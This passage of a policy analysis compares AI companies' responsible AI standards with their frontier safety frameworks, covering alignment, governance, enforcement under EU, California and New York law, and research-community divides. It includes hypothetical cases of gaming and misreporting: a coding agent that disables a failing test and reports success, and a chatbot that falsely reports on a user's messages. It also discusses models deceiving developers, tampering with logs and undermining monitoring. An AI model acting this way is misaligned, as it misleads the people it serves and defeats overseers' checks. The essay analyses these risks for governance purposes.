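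On a less charitable reading, IBM kept its promise only in form. It had agreed to publish a framework "focused on severe risks", with thresholds, but instead described its general governance in a post with "safety" and "framework" in the title. IBM does not argue in the post that its models are too small to need thresholds. If that was its reason, it could have said so and named the model size or level of ability at which it would start testing. Cohere's policy shows that a company that supplies models to businesses can publish something more specific without copying the largest developers.

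Both readings can be true, since a model can pose little severe risk while its developer falls short of a commitment. The text of the post better supports the second. The first may well explain why IBM saw little need to do more, but it holds only while IBM's models remain well behind the frontier, and employees have no way to tell from the post when that has changed.

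## Why does alignment appear in one kind of document and hardly in the other?

Google DeepMind and now Microsoft name the problem of alignment in their frontier frameworks, while the responsible AI documents mostly cover parts of it under other names, such as human oversight. The kind of document can't fully explain this difference, because Microsoft's first frontier framework did not track loss of control, and IBM lists misaligned actions in a catalogue for ordinary business products.

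Five explanations are plausible. More than one can be true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Reasoning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Companies wrote their principles for systems that classified things and pursued no goals | Alignment enters responsible AI documents when companies revise them, and recent frontier frameworks include it from the start |
| Unit of assessment | A standard judges a product in use, and a framework judges a model | Risks that depend on use belong to standards, and risks that come with the model belong to frameworks |
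| Severity | Alignment matters to a frontier framework only as a route to catastrophe | Frameworks cover misalignment that could end in loss of control and omit the everyday kind |
| Outside templates | Companies list what summits, industry bodies and laws ask for | A company's list changes after the templates change |
| Measurement and profession | Fairness and privacy have established tests and specialists, while alignment came from a separate research community | Alignment stays out, or stays vague, where a company lacks tests for it and people who work on it |

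### Date

In 2018, it would have been odd to ask whether a face recognition system was pursuing its developers' aims. Companies now sell agents that act for their users, and their responsible AI documents have changed accordingly. Microsoft writes that systems that retain memory, use tools and take actions need controls such as agent identities, tool permissions and monitoring. In 2025, IBM added agentic risks to its risk atlas and Google mentioned users' goals in its principles. These changes are what we would expect if the two kinds of document differ because of when they were first written.

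But alignment was already a research subject in 2018. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics research to the mid-2010s, and safety researchers worked on alignment first. The companies could have included it in their principles.

Microsoft also announced no change to its six principles when it rebuilt its Standard in 2026, which suggests that their age isn't the only reason they leave out alignment. Microsoft could reasonably argue that alignment already belongs under accountability, or under reliability and safety. If so, the word is missing because of how Microsoft classifies the problem, not because of when it wrote the principles.

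The explanation fits frontier frameworks less well. Microsoft published its first framework in February 2025, when companies were already building agents, but left out loss of control.

### Unit of assessment

Microsoft comes close to giving this explanation. Its frontier framework says that the company's broader programme handles risks that are "heavily shaped by use case" and by laws and norms that differ between regions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) draws a similar line between risks that most countries recognise and those that people in different cultures may see differently. Instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous everywhere, but whether a chatbot's joke demeans someone can depend on where they live.

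This is a good explanation of why most frontier frameworks leave out fairness, but a weaker one of why standards leave out alignment. An agent's behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and access that a product team gives it, as well as on its training. Microsoft's rebuilt Standard also now has a layer for models, where a rule about a model's aims would clearly fit.

The unit of assessment cannot fully explain which document Microsoft chooses for a risk. Microsoft added harmful manipulation to the frontier framework in the same update as loss of control, although it recognises that risks from persuasion "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts". Judged by the unit of assessment alone, manipulation should have gone into the Responsible AI Standard.

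### Severity

According to the Frontier Model Forum, frontier frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

- The model adds to the danger, compared with existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, for example by costing tens of billions of dollars.
- There is a credible path to that harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could happen very quickly or be impossible to reverse.

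A chatbot that deletes one user's messages clearly does not meet the criterion of scale. An agent that secretly weakens the software monitoring other agents might meet all four criteria. Both could be misalignment, but a company applying these criteria would put only the second in its frontier framework.

The frameworks mostly address misalignment because of what it might lead to. Google DeepMind is concerned with models that could undermine human control. The European Union's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, lists misalignment among several possible sources of loss of control, along with self-replication and power-seeking.

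Microsoft's first framework left out loss of control, although few risks are more severe. The requirement for a credible path to harm may explain the omission. The Frontier Model Forum warns developers against "becoming overly speculative", and Microsoft limits its framework to capabilities that could emerge in the short to medium term. Perhaps loss of control came to seem more credible during 2025, as agents improved, but Microsoft has not given this as its reason for adding it later.

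This also explains only why a frontier framework would ignore the mailbox chatbot. A responsible AI standard has no minimum level of harm, so the explanation doesn't account for why such a standard would ignore the chatbot too.

### Outside templates

Microsoft's change log links the 2026 update of its framework to new rules in Europe, New York and California, and the contents of the update are consistent with that. The European Code, as quoted by METR, specifies four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Microsoft's first framework covered two of them, and the updated one covers all four. Unlike the unit of assessment, the Code's list explains why Microsoft added manipulation.

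Microsoft also drew on the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report, which described AI acting "in ways that conflict with human intentions or values" as part of an emerging area of consensus. But the report found only that each member company covered at least two of three broad areas, so it put little pressure on a company that had left this area out.

Google DeepMind is harder to explain this way. It added deceptive alignment to its framework in February 2025, five months before the European Code was final. Drafts of the Code were already public and may have had some influence. But Google's promises at Seoul did not mention alignment, and IBM made the same promises without publishing any thresholds.

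The division between the templates may have begun among researchers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) argue that international reports on AI safety concentrate on technical control and largely neglect bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness but not catastrophic risks. They overstate the first point, since the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* has a section on bias. But if they are broadly right, companies that copy these templates also copy the researchers' division.

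### Measurement

Companies can test for fairness by comparing error rates, but they have no test for alignment that is as widely accepted. OpenAI's frontier policy, which METR quotes, puts a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine its safeguards in a separate research category. OpenAI says risks in this category either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or do not directly cause severe harm.

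xAI has nevertheless set a number. It uses a test called MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. In the policy METR reviewed, xAI would release a model that was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. A company can therefore set a threshold for a propensity, but a model that lied 45% of the time would pass this one.

Microsoft included loss of control in its frontier framework despite having no test for it, but did not define the four levels of risk for it because a test was lacking. The lack of a test is probably a greater problem for a responsible AI standard, because a reviewer needs evidence that a product team has met each requirement.

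The lack of a single test for alignment doesn't explain why it is missing from the principles above those requirements. Microsoft made "AI systems should treat all people fairly" a principle, though nobody has a single test for that either.

### The ethics and safety communities

AI ethics grew out of research on how automated systems affect society, and gained momentum as documented harms accumulated. Bo and colleagues list its main principles as fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability. Four of the five also appear among Microsoft's six principles. This overlap suggests that the company was drawing on the same ideas, though it doesn't show that ethics researchers wrote Microsoft's list.

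AI safety has different origins. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces the AI safety community to ideas including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The community spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia. But Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, describes the AI safety community's members as spread across technology companies, academia and policy organisations.

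The boundary between AI ethics and AI safety is partly a matter of habit. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining AI safety as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers talk about their own field. That definition would count work on fairness as safety research. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people sometimes treat alignment as a third camp and sometimes as part of either ethics or safety.

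#### How far apart are they?

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, then mapped which authors had worked together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Only 16.9% of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

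Their evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 5% of researchers lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was 86.4% when the group labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people co-author papers with very many others. The work of 51% of the researchers also had a mixture of safety and ethics keywords, so many do not belong to only one group.

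*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% of the papers scored low on both. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

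These scores are rough. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only modestly with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later agreement figure is not fully independent. The study also doesn't compare these fields with other pairs, and most papers on any narrow subject probably ignore the neighbouring ones.

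The fields meet most directly over value alignment, which is a more useful finding for company documents. Reward modelling, which teaches a model what people prefer, was a topic in about 25% of the papers that bridged the fields and 38% of those that attacked the other field's approach, but only 10% of those that ignored the other field. The bridging papers use such methods to address ethical questions, while the critical ones question whether a single target can represent values on which people disagree.

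Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. The companies use the word in both senses. Google DeepMind's framework is about control, while IBM's pillar of "Fairness and Human Value Alignment" is closer to the ethical meaning. A team writing one set of rules for a whole company might reasonably prefer a less disputed term, such as human oversight.

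Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than those in social or governance research. Researchers who study AI's social effects saw more advantage in using studies with human participants over methods such as automated benchmarks than technical researchers did. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had given up a $300,000 study with human participants after losing a grant.

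This difference could make alignment research harder to use in a responsible AI standard. Microsoft's 2022 rules on oversight concern whether real people can control a product in realistic conditions, which an automated test of a model does not show. But the survey is only indirect evidence about the people who write company rules, because most participants worked in universities and the researchers recruited mainly through a conference intended to bring the fields together.

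#### Why each side has its priorities

Many ethics researchers think that focusing on hypothetical catastrophes takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. After an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) replied by pointing to the exploitation of workers, theft of data, spread of synthetic media and concentration of power. DAIR also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" because such language attributes agency to machines when the companies that build them should be accountable.

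That objection gives a company a serious reason to keep misalignment out of its standard. If the rules describe the mailbox chatbot as pursuing its own aim, the product team may seem less responsible for the deleted messages. But a developer can still be responsible for a model that tends to hide its mistakes, just as a carmaker is responsible for a car that pulls to the left.

Safety researchers start from the size of the possible loss. More than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) had already described some researchers who thought long-term problems dwarfed near-term ones, and others who considered the long-term problems overblown.

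They disagree about the facts as well as the priorities. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate such risks. Safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), while the averages for academics and engineers were both above 3.

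Some engineers complain that ethics research's calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. Microsoft's published rules, however, are far more detailed on fairness than on loss of control.

#### Proposals to bring them together

Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. They also want conferences to have joint sessions and mixed panels of reviewers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would begin with problems the fields share, such as how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, earlier research found that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. Studying this interference inside a company would need both the people who test for bias and the people who train models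 to refuse requests.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for an older approach that requires less agreement. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people support the same policy for different reasons. An ethics researcher might want companies to keep complete records of what their agents do so that users can challenge decisions, while a safety researcher might want the same records to detect deception. A company could require these records in its responsible AI standard without deciding what alignment means.

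### Anthropic and OpenAI

Two other companies address alignment even when a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how the companies want their models to behave in everyday use, including whose instructions to follow and what honesty requires. The mailbox chatbot's false report would violate either document, even though nobody was in serious danger.

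The two companies' frontier policies were narrower. At the end of 2025, METR listed weapons, cyberattacks and AI research among the threats these policies covered, but not misalignment. Alignment was therefore a general aim for the companies' models, but it was largely absent from the thresholds that controlled their release.

This counts against the idea that a company can care about alignment only because misalignment could lead to catastrophe. It also shows that a company can state an aim before it can reliably measure whether its models meet it, although publishing the aim doesn't prove that they do. The professional explanation fits better, since both companies have long employed alignment researchers to work on how their models behave.

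### Which explanations survive

Alignment appears in frontier frameworks mainly as a threat to human control, and severity is the strongest explanation for this. Outside templates best explain why Microsoft added loss of control when it did, and both the company's change log and the European list of risks support this explanation. Neither severity nor outside templates explain much about responsible AI standards.

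Measurement is the most convincing explanation for the standards, but it explains only their detailed requirements. The separation between research communities may explain why the principles lack the word "alignment", and why Google DeepMind, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, included misalignment before Microsoft did. The evidence for this is indirect because none of the studies examined who wrote the companies' documents. The unit of assessment better explains why frontier frameworks leave out fairness than why standards leave out alignment. Date is the weakest of the five explanations on its own, although the arrival of agents clearly gave companies a reason to write new rules.

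Future revisions could help show whether the main obstacle is measurement or reliance on outside templates. If it is measurement, Microsoft would be expected to start requiring a pass mark for task adherence as its tests improve, even without a legal obligation. If templates matter more, Microsoft will probably add that requirement only after a regulator or standards body has written it first.

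## Who answers for each document, inside the company and before the law?

At Microsoft, largely the same senior people oversee the Responsible AI Standard and the frontier framework, although frontier models need a separate approval. Google reviews models separately from the applications built on them. Its frontier framework no longer names the councils that once had a role in it. Regulators in Europe and California can now enforce parts of a frontier framework. No regulator enforces a responsible AI standard itself, but other laws cover many of the same issues.

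### Who decides at Microsoft

According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the Office of Responsible AI administers the Standard and defines the "restricted uses" that the company limits. In 2025, the Office started a programme for new capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, leads the wider programme. The Responsible AI Council provides senior oversight and meets every quarter under Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. Leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, and "champions" in the product groups help teams apply the Standard from day to day.

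Scott is also Microsoft's executive vice president of AI. He is therefore well placed to change how the company builds AI, but he also helps oversee technology for which he is partly responsible.

Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly meet the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Microsoft says these meetings are meant to give the board visibility and bring responsible AI into its discussions of strategy and risk, which is less than asking the board to approve a release.

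Under Microsoft's frontier framework, frontier models go through a separate final step, in which the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program" or their delegates decide whether to release the model. For example, if specialists score a new model high for help with cyberattacks, and safeguards bring the score down to medium, the officers receive both scores with a recommendation to release it. Whoever decides must also judge whether the staff behind the recommendation made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and to reduce its risks.

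Microsoft's framework does not name these officers, who may include Smith and Scott. It also sets no minimum rank for a delegate and does not require the delegate to come from outside the division that built the model. An outsider therefore knows that a senior person is supposed to be accountable for each release, but not who.

It is less clear who can block the release of an ordinary product. Microsoft checks these products centrally before release, and a restricted use can rule one out. But it describes the Office's role in a Sensitive Use review as providing guidance, which leaves open what happens if a product team wants to go ahead against that guidance.

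The people responsible for the two documents overlap. The Chief Responsible AI Officer must review any change to frontier practices before Microsoft adopts it. The officers who approve frontier releases are also, by definition, responsible for the governance programme that includes the Standard. If neither document covered a risk, these people would be well placed to notice, though neither role specifically requires them to look for such gaps.

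#### Audits and staff concerns

Microsoft says its frontier framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Internal auditors can check whether staff ran the required tests and whether the right person signed the decision. But they work for the company, and Microsoft does not promise in the framework to publish their findings.

Over the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the American and British government institutes that test AI. These outside experts test particular systems, but an outside audit would also have to establish whether Microsoft follows its own rules.

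Under the frontier framework, staff independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside testers. This is a useful protection because developers under pressure to release a model might not want to wait for another test.

Employees can report concerns about the framework, or about AI governance in general, through Microsoft's existing channels. They can do so anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Microsoft recently updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns. It also reports that 99% of employees have completed the latest edition of its business conduct course, which features responsible AI prominently. But completing a course is weak evidence that an employee would feel safe reporting a vice president.

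### Who decides at Google

Google separates the review of models from the review of applications. Its *Progress Report* (February 2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Applications go through centralised expert risk reviews and several other launch forums. A new Gemini model would therefore go to the Launch Review forum, while a shopping assistant built on it would go through the application reviews.

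The AI Principles guide both kinds of launch review. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council also evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the principles. Its co-chairs are Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, an undated web page, describes the council as advising and partnering with teams on the company's highest-impact work, but does not mention a power to stop a project.

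Two other councils deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, which concentrates on extreme risks. Google DeepMind (2025) said in April of that year that the council advises on safety measures. The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

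In Google's own descriptions, a forum inside the laboratory that builds the models therefore has the clearest power of approval. Alphabet's directors take part through an advisory council.

The separation affects who checks alignment. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that can carry out tasks on websites. A second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks any that do not match what the user wants. Since this safeguard is part of an application, the application reviewers would presumably check whether it works. The Frontier Safety Framework covers whether the underlying model could undermine human control.

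#### The missing names

The first version of that framework, from May 2024, named no governance body. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said that when a model reached an alert threshold, bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or the Google Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company carried out the framework.

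Seven months later, in version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced all three names with an "appropriate governance function", a phrase it kept in version 3.1. The governance section in version 3.1 is only one paragraph long. In it, Google DeepMind says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that it has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures.

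A company may have good reasons to leave out committee names. If the framework included them, Google would have to revise it whenever committees merged or changed titles. But the names in version 2.0 let outsiders ask whether a particular council had approved a particular plan.

Google also removed its wording about stopping work. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before safeguards were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold.

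Under version 3.1, a model that has reached a threshold needs approval before external deployment, so Google can still block its release. But if a model reaches the cyber CCL, for example, Google can continue developing it without first showing that the safeguards against misuse work, as long as it considers the security of the weights adequate. Microsoft's promise to pause over a risk it cannot reduce covers development as well as deployment.

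#### The criticism

The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section "thin". Its author, who belongs to the research organisation GovAI but was writing in a personal capacity, says the section doesn't explain who makes each decision, how staff take a problem to more senior people, who has the power to stop a release, or how Google settles disputes between its teams. The author also criticises Google for saying that it may involve outside experts "as needed" without explaining when it would involve them or what information they would receive.

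Google had given part of an answer two months before it published version 3.1. If the Launch Review forum approves model releases, it can presumably refuse them. But the framework doesn't identify this forum as the "appropriate governance function", and the forum's existence doesn't settle who would win a disagreement. The criticism therefore describes the framework fairly, but it doesn't show that Google lacks working procedures.

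Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (February 2025) described Tom Lue as Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance. Combining the two jobs makes it easier to keep the framework consistent with the law. But a general counsel also has to protect the company from legal claims, which can be a reason to promise less in the framework.

Google says it will review at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The results go to internal governance bodies. Google does not name an auditor or promise to publish the results, but outside organisations do test its models. The UK AI Security Institute had early access to Gemini 3, and independent evaluators such as Apollo Research also assessed it.

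Version 3.1 includes no channel for staff to report concerns. Employees may well have one under Google's general policies, but the framework doesn't direct them to it. Microsoft's framework is therefore more useful to an employee who believes a team has skipped a test. IBM has no comparable frontier framework, and its Responsible Technology Board oversees its AI.

### What the frontier laws require

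Companies used to disclose most of this voluntarily. In April 2025, for example, Microsoft answered a questionnaire on AI risk under the G7's Hiroshima process. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) followed three days later. Since then, binding rules for the most capable models have taken effect in the European Union and California, and New York's will follow in January 2027. All three sets of rules carry penalties.

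The European Union's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, and both Microsoft and Google have signed it. The European Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not merely for breaking the Code.

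California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act places its main duties on developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had much higher fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the state then reduced them and brought the act closer to California's.

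| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Publication | The developer gives its framework to the EU's AI Office, and publishes a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The developer publishes its framework, and any material change within 30 days | Largely as in California |
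| Assigned responsibility | The developer assigns responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the company | The framework describes the developer's internal governance | Largely as in California |
| Whistleblowing | Signatories promise not to retaliate, and remind staff of their policy every year | Protection for staff who work on severe risks, and an anonymous channel | Apparently no special protection in the act; general labour law applies |
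| Loss of control | One of four risks that every signatory must assess | Included in the definition of catastrophic risk | Largely as in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California law requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a promise made voluntarily at Seoul can become a legal duty there. If Google skipped a test that its framework requires before a release, the state's attorney general could sue, even if the model had harmed nobody. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework.

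#### Responsibility and whistleblowing

Neither the European nor the Californian rules require a company to tell the public who approves a release. Google's paragraph on governance closely resembles the Code's commitment on assigning responsibility across all levels of a company, and Google may have written it partly to show that it complies. Google may also have given the AI Office details it has not published, including who makes the decisions.

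California gives special whistleblower protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation.

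A product engineer who happens to discover that a model is tampering with its logs might not qualify for this protection. If not, she would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report violations of the law.

#### Loss of control

The European Code requires signatories to decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, including the risk of loss of control. Microsoft's public framework has no risk levels for loss of control, so if the company releases a model with systemic risk, it will probably need to give the AI Office such levels.

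California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One way such an incident can happen is that a model evades its developer's or user's control.

The act also requires a developer to report when a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if no harm has occurred. This applies only if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's usual deadline is 72 hours.

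Such a report might be required if an agent altered the records its developer uses to monitor it. No report would be required for the mailbox chatbot, because it misled a user about her messages but created no risk of catastrophe.

#### Which models the laws cover

These duties apply to a company only if it has a model above the relevant threshold. On the rough estimate given earlier, MAI-Thinking-1 falls below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Microsoft has published documents for an image model, MAI-Image-1, under the European Code, but they concern transparency, not severe risks. So although Microsoft revised its framework in response to these laws, it is unclear whether the framework is legally binding yet for any of its own models.

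Google is much more likely to be in scope because it develops some of the world's largest models. The GovAI analysis treats version 3.1 as partly describing how Google meets its regulatory obligations.

### The laws closest to responsible AI standards

No law requires Microsoft to follow its Responsible AI Standard or Google to follow its AI Principles. A company could abandon a principle without breaking the law, as long as it did not mislead customers about it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive commercial claims, which could include a false claim that a company had tested a product for bias.

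Discrimination and privacy laws, which are much older than the frontier laws, apply to AI systems and cover conduct that the principles address. If a hiring tool unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, a rejected applicant may be able to sue, whatever the developer's standard says about fairness. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies can face fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and individuals can claim compensation.

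These laws often apply first to the customer. An employer that buys a biased hiring tool may be liable for the tool's decisions, even though another company built it. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. A developer that has measured the differences between groups, as goal F1 of Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires, can help a customer prepare for such an audit, but the legal duty remains the employer's.

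The European AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are the closest legal equivalent to a responsible AI standard. They cover systems used for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to education. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records, give customers instructions, and make their systems appropriately accurate and secure.

The Act's rule on human oversight is especially close to Microsoft's goal A5. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand it, override its output and stop it, and they must be aware of automation bias. For a recruitment tool sold in Europe, much of what Microsoft already expects of its teams under A5 would become a legal duty.

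The European Union has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. The Commission will therefore be able to fine developers over severe risks from general-purpose models more than a year before the high-risk rules on bias and human oversight take effect.

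Microsoft has begun to prepare for these legal duties. It uses its Sensitive Use programme as an early indication of which products may be legally regulated, and it is trying to turn legal concepts in areas such as healthcare, law enforcement and biometric identification into shared internal rules. A failure in that process would today breach only internal policy, but it could become evidence against the company once the duties apply.

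### Which document is easier to enforce?

The frontier framework is now the more enforceable document, at least for a company with a model in scope. In California, the attorney general can compare the published text with what the company did and seek a penalty if the two don't match. Nobody has an equivalent power over Microsoft's Standard or Google's principles. The Standard would also be hard to enforce this way without a public text of its current version.

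The penalties may matter less than the duty to publish. Alphabet's 2024 revenue was about $350 billion, so a European fine of 3% of revenue would be about $10.5 billion. A single violation in California would cost at most $1 million, which is trivial for Alphabet, but a lawsuit could still force the company to explain its decisions in public.

One drawback of this kind of enforcement is that it makes specific promises legally riskier for a company, because the state can punish it for breaking them. If Google's framework still required the AGI Safety Council to review its implementation, a missed review would be easy to identify. It is harder to show that an unnamed "appropriate governance function" has failed to act.

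There is no direct evidence that Google removed the names for this reason. Version 3.0 appeared a week before California's governor signed the act, although the legislature had already passed it. Google may simply have wanted more flexibility, but the law gives it little reason to put the names back.

Anthropic and OpenAI have dealt with the problem by publishing separate compliance frameworks for the Californian and European rules, according to the GovAI author. This lets a company include more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy without necessarily making them legally binding. The author considers the separation unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to copy it. A single framework makes it easier to tell which promises the company has a legal duty to keep.

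The law still gives more people a way to challenge the harms that responsible AI standards address than those that frontier safety frameworks address. Under California's frontier act, only the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that ignores its framework. A job applicant who is rejected because of a biased hiring tool may be able to go to court herself, even if she doesn't know what is in the developer's standard.

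## Does the split leave failures that nobody owns?

In their written policies, Microsoft and Google assign every failure to someone. Microsoft's frontier framework covers risks to national security and large-scale public safety, and passes all other risks to the company's wider AI governance. Google DeepMind similarly relies on Google's other responsibility practices. A failure can still go unowned if nobody in those wider programs has to look for it, or if the people who find it never tell those who test frontier models.

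### An agent that switches off a test

Suppose a company sells a coding agent. A customer's billing program is failing an automated test that checks whether invoices add up, and she asks the agent to fix the problem. The agent disables the test and reports success, so her invoices are still wrong and she no longer gets a warning.

If Microsoft built both the agent and the model it runs on, and the model is in scope, the frontier framework applies first. Specialists record what the model can do. A programmer could repair a fault like this in a few hours at most, so the ability to repair it would score low or medium for advanced autonomy. Disabling the test is easier than repairing the program, so it wouldn't raise the score. The framework has no levels for loss of control to compare this behavior with. Unless the model scores high on something else, it moves on to the Responsible AI Program,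 and nobody has been required to find out how often it cheats.

The Responsible AI Standard then applies to the agent as a product. The team identifies it as an agent, so the scenario requirements for agents also apply. Microsoft has not published those requirements, but it lists four of the dangers its engineers now look for: tool misuse, permission escalation, interference between agents, and memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in an agent's memory. Disabling the test might count as tool misuse, because the agent used an editing tool to do something the customer didn't want.

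Under the 2022 text, the team would also need evidence that the agent is fit for the purpose of repairing software. It might run the agent on 200 faulty programs and count the repairs. If the team counts a repair whenever no test fails, cheating will improve the agent's result. To catch this, the team also has to check that every test still runs. A well-designed test of task adherence would include that check, but no published Microsoft rule requires it.

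The product team judges this evidence, subject to central review before release. The agent might also qualify for Sensitive Use review, as Copilot Cowork did because of its agentic capabilities.

If the customer discovers the disabled test after release, she can report it to the Microsoft Security Response Center. The center classifies reports using the company's AI "Bug Bar", which lists common security weaknesses and content problems and assigns each a severity. The center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classified 28% of these cases (roughly 170) as "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% (roughly 45) as "not a safety harm".

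Her report could easily be rejected too, because no attacker was involved and nobody was hurt. Microsoft doesn't describe the rejected cases individually, so we can't tell from the figures whether it dismissed any real misalignment. But a security team has good reason to treat a disabled test as an ordinary bug and return it to the product team, which may then fix this agent without checking whether other products built on the same model behave the same way.

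Many Microsoft engineers use a coding agent, GitHub Copilot, under safeguards that include automated tests and human review of its changes. If the agent disables a test, the company depends more heavily on the human reviewer, who has to notice the missing test in what may be a long list of changes. For more sensitive code, Microsoft also limits which models the agent may use.

Google's assessment of the model under version 3.1 would probably end sooner. If the model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level, Google DeepMind considers its risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. This conclusion covers only the harms in the framework, so it is not a claim that the model is honest. The result would be the same whether the model disables one test in ten or one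 in ten thousand.

Google's responsible AI process therefore has to handle the disabled test. The relevant rule is the promise in the AI Principles to align with user goals, but Google has published no way to test whether an agent meets it. The application reviewers would decide whether the agent is ready.

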